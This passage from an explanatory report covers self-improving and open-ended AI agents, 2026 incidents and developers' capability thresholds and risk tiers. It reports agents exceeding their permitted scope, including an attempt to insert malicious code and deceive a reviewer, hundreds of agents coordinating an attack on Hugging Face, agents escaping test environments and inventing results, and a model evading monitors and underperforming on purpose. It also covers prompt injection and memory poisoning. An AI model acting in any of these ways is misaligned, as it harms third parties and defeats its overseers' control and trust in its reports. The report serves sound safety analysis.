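4. If it had, Voyager saved the program as a skill to reuse. After four failed attempts, it moved on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the study. One of those agents, AutoGPT, breaks a broad goal into subgoals but doesn't save skills or use a separate check on whether it succeeded. AutoGPT made iron tools in all three of its trials but never made a diamond tool, which Voyager did in one of its three.

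Wang and colleagues then put Voyager in a new Minecraft world with four unfamiliar tasks. It completed all of them in every attempt, while AutoGPT completed none. Without its saved skills, Voyager failed only one attempt but needed more rounds for every task, so its memory mainly made it faster.

Of the systems here, Voyager went furthest in choosing its own subgoals and checking whether it had met them. But it learned in Minecraft, a game that gives reliable feedback, such as an error when a player tries to make a shovel without enough wood. An agent that reads a false web page may never find out that the page is false.

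Research agents browse the real web, but their tasks usually have a definite end. OpenAI's deep research, released in 2025, takes a question, spends up to about half an hour searching and reading, then writes a report with sources. It chooses its own searches and follows unexpected leads, but the user decides whether to continue the research. A programmer could remove that limit by asking the agent after each report what to study next and feeding its reply back in. If the agent also saved notes, it would be very close to the open-ended agent in the third instruction.

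### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some recent systems modify their own code. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of versions. In each round it selects a version, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Because the archive keeps weaker versions, a change that looks useless at first can lead to a better one later.

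Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues say that the models had probably seen SWE-bench in training, which makes the Polyglot result a useful second check. The system also did better than one that couldn't improve the agent making the changes and one that built only on its latest version.

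The language models' weights stayed the same. The system improved through changes to the code around the models, such as better editing tools, and it could return to earlier versions in the archive. It couldn't change how it selected versions or maintained the archive, and it ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Its test scores gave it a definite measure of success, which an agent told to "learn all you can" wouldn't have.

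Later systems have removed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses what to develop based partly on the success of an agent's descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. That paper calls Hyperagents "fully open-ended", but it uses the term more loosely than Hughes and colleagues, whose definition also requires people to keep learning from what the system produces.

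These self-rewriting systems improve mainly by running tests, so they are still some way from an agent that studies whatever it finds online. But a developer could combine the parts by giving a browsing agent Voyager's method of setting tasks, a permanent memory and permission to edit its own code.

### Risks of open-ended learning

Prompt injection is harder to detect when the goal is open-ended. If an agent comparing suppliers' prices starts reading about passwords, a monitoring program can flag the change. For an agent learning all it can about computing, the same reading looks normal. An open-ended agent also visits pages that its user never chose. If it saves a hostile instruction in its notes, the instruction may affect it days later, after the page has gone.

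False material can spread through an agent's memory in the same way. NELL's designers tried to prevent this by combining methods that make different mistakes. If two methods are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if both rely on copies of the same false article, they can be wrong together as often as one alone. An agent that treats agreement between websites as confirmation has this weakness, and someone who wants to mislead it can publish the same claim on several sites.

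The agent may also adopt subgoals that nobody asked for. While studying a disease, it might decide it needs access to paid journals or a larger budget. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system may pursue a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, or satisfy the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. A milder problem is that it may spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins. The researchers describe how to steer such a system while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

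The wider the goal, the harder it is to list in advance what the agent must not do. A user who wants three prices can limit the agent to three websites, but a user who wants it to learn about computer security has to allow much wider reading, and may not think to forbid it from trying out what it learns on someone else's server.

Finally, the agent never finishes its work, so there is no natural point for a person to review it. Carlson and colleagues planned for a person to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day keeping NELL on track, but they made little use of this in the 67-day run. NELL accepted about 3,700 facts per round, and a round took about a day, so someone checking for 15 minutes a day would have had about a quarter of a second per fact. Checking a sample is more practical. The team's samples of 100 facts were enough to reveal the drop from 90% to 57%, but the team had to choose when to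 take them. Review also gets harder if the agent makes real discoveries, because a person must understand them before judging whether the agent should continue.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests acted outside their permitted scope. The agents had definite tasks, so these incidents are evidence about how far capable agents may go to reach a difficult goal, but only indirect evidence about open-ended learning.

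The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found one such case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents with access to the open internet took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
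|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

AISI gives the totals, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction. About one Mythos 5 run in five went out of scope, compared with 8% of runs overall, so the rate differed widely between models. The runs were not fully independent, though, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

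In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it, who rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert and has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the case its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

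The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved many more agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the company. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. People had believed that only one or two agents were responsible.

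These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

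METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents escaped from a test environment, invented results or did something their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show a recurring problem, but calculating its rate would require knowing how many times people ran those agents.

There are good reasons not to apply AISI's results directly to everyday use. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of the 122 runs. It deliberately provided internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the versions it tested were not the publicly available ones. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test, and it has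 seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

Those conditions explain only part of what happened, because in some runs agents went out of scope even though they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people online, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. It says that in several cases the agents' attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

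The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own. A developer may benefit from making its models look powerful, but that motive doesn't explain AISI's findings, because AISI doesn't sell models.

Researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). AISI is nevertheless adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and its evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default.

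## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. They test each dangerous ability separately because an overall rating of a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. For example, a single language model can write poems, explain tax forms and find security flaws in software, but only the last of these could help someone attack a hospital's computers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds capability thresholds in most of them.

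A speech recogniser that can only transcribe does not need to be tested for dangerous abilities. If a general model has a dangerous ability, that matters for every chat assistant or agent built on it, though an agent's tools make the ability easier to use.

### How a developer makes a threshold

OpenAI's lower threshold for biology shows the usual steps.

1. Describe a harm. Here, a person with little training makes a known biological weapon.
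2. Name the ability that would make the harm feasible. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed.
3. Test the model for that ability.
4. Attach safeguards that the developer must have in place if the model passes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first limits the harms it considers using five criteria, all of which an ability must meet, according to The Decoder. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

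OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the third step. One has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score needed to beat four-fifths of the virologists. Astra scored 55.8%.

Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They give the model tools, try different prompts and sometimes use a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. Otherwise a refusal can look like ignorance. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the line of 80%. That is 38 correct answers, but Astra also refused or only partly answered some questions for safety reasons. OpenAI counts all of these as successes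 to get an upper limit:

(38 + 16) / 60 = 90%

SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. That method would give Astra 38/44 on this test, or about 86%. Astra is above the line by either method and would fall below it only if refusals counted as wrong answers.

Even a well-run test of this kind is indirect, because it measures whether a model can answer questions about laboratory problems, while the harm depends on whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. OpenAI accepts that studies of people in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

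### Three developers' frameworks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Fields | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; harmful actions by the model itself | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cybersecurity; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
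| Example of a line | CB-1: can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | High: can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Manipulation: can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm (2025 wording) |
| What crossing it triggers | Safeguards to match, such as filters that block dangerous answers | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A documented safety case, which an internal body must approve before broad release |

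Anthropic and OpenAI set similar lower thresholds for biology, but their upper thresholds differ. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without a person. Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon. A model that made an expert much faster but couldn't do the expert's job might cross OpenAI's upper threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

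Cybersecurity is another difference, because Anthropic restricts access to a dangerous cyber ability without having a formal threshold for it. The policy evaluations listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not hacking. Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model and Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, as Anthropic's strongest so far in cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, while Fable 5.1 is on general sale.

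Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches one. In April 2026, it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes these as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

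### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to define risk tiers for models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Developers choose where to set the tiers, but must define them by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or withhold the model.

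The Code can lead a developer to restore a risk area it has dropped. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service (Fortune, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included tiers for harmful manipulation as well as the other three risks. OpenAI (2026) says it wrote this document to show how its practices match the Code and California's law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

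The Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so a developer that reused its levels for cyber capabilities would no longer meet the requirement for an unreached tier once a model reached Critical.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level for cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without a person's help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

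In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and its release began two days later.

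Several tests showed a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's own containment tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products (Irregular, an outside tester) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
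| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

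The most direct evidence came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, though experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

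Irregular's results are less conclusive. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. But Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Even so, OpenAI describes successes against only one browser and one operating system, and its threshold refers to "many" systems without giving a number. The trials show beyond reasonable doubt that Astra has a dangerous ability, but whether that ability meets the threshold's exact wording is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

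The safeguards had to cover both criminals who might use Astra and harmful actions that Astra might take by itself. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test with tempting but forbidden targets, Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade these monitors when testers tell it to, and that it is harder to monitor than Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitors may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

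Users can do much more with Astra if they have the access given to approved defenders. In a test of writing demonstration attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with the public version's standard safeguards and 92% with the safeguards for approved defenders. Testing only the public version would have greatly understated the harm Astra could do.

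Astra's other ratings rested on weaker evidence. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. The model passed three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thinks two of them may no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. It passed none of the four tests for Critical. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI rated Astra below High, partly because of its result on a test of 41 real errors from OpenAI's research, of which it resolved 32 (78%).

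### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's two biological lines

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as past the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Anthropic's Transparency Hub summary (2026) gives different kinds of evidence for the two decisions.

For CB-1, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with earlier models and found it about as capable as ones it had "conservatively" treated as able to give significant help with known weapons, so it used the same kind of safeguards. It had taken the same approach with Claude Opus 4, reporting in that model's *System card* (2025) that it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the relevant level of help. More than a year later, Anthropic still wrote in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model had passed CB-1. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5.5 as above the threshold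 as a precaution, and has not shown that a novice could make a weapon with it.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on specialists who tried to get useful help from Opus 5.5. The model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts.

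This is reasonable evidence about whether the model can replace experts, but weaker evidence about whether it can help them, because a specialist could correct many of the errors and supply the missing ideas. Anthropic seems to recognise the remaining risk, because it also restricts access to biology research abilities that could be used for good or harm, even though Opus 5.5 is below CB-2.

The judgement on Opus 5.5 also affects smaller models. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below CB-2 because the model was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. For the still smaller Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated biology tests. Comparing models this way saves time, but an error about the leading model would carry over to the others. A smaller model may also be stronger in one area. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test, though it had trouble applying the result.

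In AI research, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on engineering problems that the company's staff had solved. Anthropic would expect a model able to replace its researchers to score 85%. The company also saw no sustained AI-driven doubling in its pace of progress. METR's outside tests were consistent with this assessment.

### Objections to developers' thresholds

AI developers set their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can also change a threshold while their models approach it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026, Anthropic changed it to the ability to replace world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification. But in June, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards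 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and still placed the model below CB-2. That decision might have been harder to defend under the old wording.

Developers can reply that they know their models best and that an early threshold may turn out to be badly chosen. Publishing each version of their thresholds lets outsiders see the changes, and testers such as Irregular, SecureBio and METR provide some check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of the company's risk reports. These outsiders can embarrass a developer, but only a regulator can stop a release, so the EU's power to restrict a model matters more than another voluntary review.

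Tests may also miss an ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower limit, because better prompts, more time or further training might bring out more ability. When testers instruct Astra to underperform, it can do so without being detected. There is no sign that it did so in the official tests, but a low score is poor evidence of safety if the model could have failed on purpose. Other faults make a model look too capable. In one biology test, some early versions of Astra worked out how many answers were correct from a label that the testers had left in the software. Developers can reduce these problems by testing helpful-only versions, using unpublished material and reading what the model did as well as its score. They can also set the threshold well below the dangerous level, to leave a margin for what the tests miss.

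Another objection is that "we cannot rule it out" describes the tester's uncertainty and not the model. That is true, but a developer still has to act before it has certainty. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of size H that has probability p. They are worth having if:

p × H > C

If the harm would cost €10 billion and the safeguards €50 million, a probability p above 0.5% is enough to justify the safeguards. Nobody knows p this precisely, but the calculation shows why a developer might reasonably act on a small chance. However, people may later mistake the precaution for a finding. Someone who sees Astra rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity could easily assume that OpenAI had equally strong evidence for both. Developers could prevent this by labelling each rating as measured or precautionary.

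The most serious objection is that developers have weakened their commitments. Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had loosened its own rules in 2025. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

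The argument for loosening the rules is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones, and the world would be no safer. In its new policy, Anthropic also separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds published safety plans and risk reports. A promise that a company can keep may be worth more than a stricter one that it would break. But a pledge to pause is most useful when developers are competing, and every developer can claim that a rival is close behind. If each one relaxes its rules because another has, the thresholds will no longer constrain anyone.

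The Astra case shows that a threshold can affect a company's decisions even if the rules behind it are unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in 2026, when Astra was already in development. It still accepted real delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra's possible Critical rating as one reason for slowing down, alongside the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The threshold's effect depended on OpenAI's willingness to apply it.

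### Specialised models outside the frameworks

A biological design tool, which predicts or proposes molecules such as proteins, may help a trained scientist design something harmful even if it cannot hold a conversation. It may also help scientists develop vaccines.

These tools can easily fall outside the schemes for general models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns "frontier AI models", and OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also focus on each company's most advanced systems. A university that trains a design tool may have no such policy, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover the tool either.

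Specialised models sometimes outperform general ones at the task they were built for. When OpenAI compared Astra's DNA designs with those of a freely available program, Astra's won only 11% of the time. A computer model scored the designs, so the result may not show which would work in a laboratory, and OpenAI is retiring the test. In another test, which involved predicting how well altered proteins would work, Astra scored 0.53 and a free protein model scored 0.29, though Astra also had that model's data. A developer therefore can't conclude that people lack dangerous design tools just because its general model falls below a biological threshold.

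The two kinds of model can also work together. A design tool usually needs a skilled user, and an agent could supply some of that skill by choosing the tool, preparing its input and interpreting the output. SecureBio asked a helpful-only version of Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The rebuilt models reached 83% of the originals' performance on average, compared with 69% for the models Sol rebuilt. Testers of a general model should therefore connect it to the best specialised tools available, as OpenAI did in one of its newer biology tests.

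Developers of narrow models could use the same steps as OpenAI, with only one field to examine. If a model crossed their threshold, they could leave hazardous data out of the next version's training set, or give access only to vetted scientists instead of publishing the weights. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so developers have to make these decisions before release. Companies that make DNA to order can add protection later by checking orders and customers, whichever model produced the design.

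## Combining the distinctions to judge risk

Performance, generality, autonomy or purpose alone can't show how risky a system is, so people who approve or regulate AI systems combine several properties into one tier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards will apply. Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so each scheme estimates it from properties that are easier to check.

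### Counting strong properties

Aguirre proposes counting how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) contains a version of this scheme.

| Tier | Strong properties | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
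| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |
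| 4 | Any system above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

A system has strong autonomy if it can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much supervision. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

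AlphaFold is in Tier 1 because it has strong intelligence but lacks generality and autonomy. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it was general but unreliable. OpenAI's o3 was both general and expert enough for Tier 2. An agent built on such a model would reach Tier 3 once it could work through long tasks unsupervised.

The Institute argues that risk grows as the three properties combine, because a system with all of them could think and act as widely as a person, but faster and in many copies. For Tier 3, it wants proof that the system will never resist being switched off. Until AI can write such proofs, which the Institute hopes will be soon, the requirement would in effect ban Tier 3 systems.

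The count leaves out the system's task. The chess program Stockfish has strong intelligence by this definition, so it would need a government audit, and a narrow model that designed pathogens would need only the same audit. Aguirre accepts that an expert virology system probably belongs in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

### Letting the worst score decide

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the deployed agent instead of the model inside it, scoring twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). One of its worked examples is a typical agent that calls outside tools while a person watches and can intervene.

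| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody oversees the agent as it runs | 2 |
| Decision scope | It makes decisions for the whole organisation | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | It runs in continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | It can carry out full transactions | 2 |
| System reach | It reaches third-party systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | Harm could affect the whole organisation or the public | 2 |
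| Persistence | It has long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Its actions are irreversible or set off others | 2 |
| Control authority | It directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | It handles regulated or highly valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | It combines information across sessions or infers new facts | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Data can leave through several tools or external routes | 3 |
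| **Total** | | **25** |
| **Average** | | **2.08** |

The agent is in the high tier because a 3 on any dimension is enough, even though its average score suggests medium risk. Full autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale also puts an agent in the high tier. High-risk agents need controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, while low-risk agents need only documentation, basic human oversight and activity logs.

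Liu and colleagues designed the rule to stop many harmless features from offsetting one dangerous one. In their examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high risk because some such systems handle regulated medical or financial data.

The published rules still use the average to separate low from medium risk, but it has no effect. A low-risk agent must score 1 on every dimension, so its average is always 1. A single score of 2 is enough to make an agent medium risk, whatever its average. The highest score therefore almost always determines the tier.

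The tiers are coarse. Of the seven example agents, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. A company with fifty agents might find thirty in the top tier and not know which to examine first.

The scores are also open to doubt. Liu and colleagues give their example agent, which handles purchasing and payments, a score of 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. By the rubric's own wording, "full transaction execution authority", the agent would score 3 and move from medium to high risk.

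### Multiplying impact by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T measures the agent's tools. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and each tool that can do something irreversible, such as a bank transfer, adds 5. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest. (Narayanan and Nagaraj call the top tier "Tier 1", while Liu and colleagues use "Tier 1" for the lowest.)

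The limit on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. For example, a hypothetical agent that searches company documents with 60 read-only tools has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. The formula gives it a score of 9.2, whereas simple addition would give it 2 + 30 = 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades.

Tools can still move an agent into a higher tier. An agent with an impact of 7, an autonomy of 3 and no tools scores 12.6, which is in the lowest tier. Fourteen read-only tools would raise its score to 15.4, which is in the middle tier.

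A more serious problem is that an agent that needs approval for every action can never leave the lowest tier. Even with the maximum values for impact and tools, it scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. This low score makes sense only if the person approving reads each request and wants to prevent harm, but a criminal using the agent will approve the harmful steps on purpose.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider framework in a simulation of 17 invented agents. They made one agent fail, and the system blocked exactly the six agents that depended on the failed agent's output. This shows that the blocking rule works as designed. But the rule doesn't use the risk score, so the simulation doesn't show whether high-scoring agents cause more harm.

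### Eight questions for the five example systems

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the main factors in an agent's risk, including the scope of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and its autonomy. These three factors, together with purpose, breadth, dangerous ability, stopping point and number of people affected, give eight questions that apply to all five example systems.

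The answers depend on the deployment, so each system here has a specific job. The last three run on the same leading model, which has dangerous abilities in biology and hacking.

| Question | Transcription tool | Voice assistant | Chat assistant | Task agent | Open-ended learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it used for? | Notes of hospital appointments | Timers and lights at home | Questions from the public | Buying office supplies | Learning about computer security |
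| How broad is it? | One task | A few fixed skills | Very broad | Broad model, one job | Very broad |
| What dangerous ability has it? | None | None | Biology and hacking | Biology and hacking | Biology and hacking |
| What can it touch? | Draft notes in patient records | Clocks and lamps | Nothing, except through its user | Supplier websites, email and company money | The open internet, its own notes and a code editor |
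| Who approves its actions? | A doctor signs each note | Nobody | The user decides what to do with each reply | A buyer approves each order | Nobody |
| When does it stop? | At the end of the recording | After each action | After each reply | When the supplier confirms the order | When a person or a limit halts it |
| How many people does it reach? | Thousands of patients | One household | Millions of users | One company and its suppliers | Anyone whose website or server it visits |
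| Can the harm be undone? | Not after a patient takes a wrong dose | Yes | Not after an attack | Partly, through returns and refunds | Often not |
| **Risk** | **Medium** | **Low** | **High** | **Medium** | **High** |
| **Deciding question** | **What is it used for?** | **What can it touch?** | **What dangerous ability has it?** | **Who approves its actions?** | **When does it stop?** |

The ratings are judgements. The deciding question is the one where a realistic change in the answer would most clearly change the rating.

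The same transcription tool would be low risk if it captioned podcasts. The voice assistant is low risk because it controls only clocks and lamps. Connecting it to the front door lock would change the rating, even if it understood speech no better.

The chat assistant's lack of tools and its pause after each reply do little to stop a user who wants to make a weapon. Safeguards against misuse would lower that risk.

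The buyer's approval keeps the task agent at medium risk. If the company removed it, a hostile web page could trick the agent into spending money before anyone noticed.

The open-ended agent is the least clear-cut case. Its rating comes from the combination of open access, no approval requirement and no fixed end. A fixed end would give a person a point at which to review its work, but limiting the agent to reading web pages might reduce the risk just as much.

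### Two systems on which the schemes disagree

The ratings of the hospital transcription tool and a very capable chat model vary widely between schemes. Suppose a company's chemists use the chat model in a plain chat window, without tools or confidential data.

| Scheme | Hospital transcription tool | Capable chat model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Tier 0, or Tier 1 if it matches expert typists | Tier 2 |
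| Liu and colleagues | High | Medium |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| EU AI Act | Usually not high-risk, unless it is part of a medical device | Depends on the use, with separate duties for the model's developer |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Not tested | Possibly above a threshold for biology |

Liu and colleagues designed their scheme for agents, but its rubric would rate the transcription tool as high risk because medical records are regulated data. The rating reflects the danger to patients' privacy but doesn't measure how often the tool gets a dose wrong. A hospital that only encrypted the files would leave the more immediate danger of dosing errors in place.

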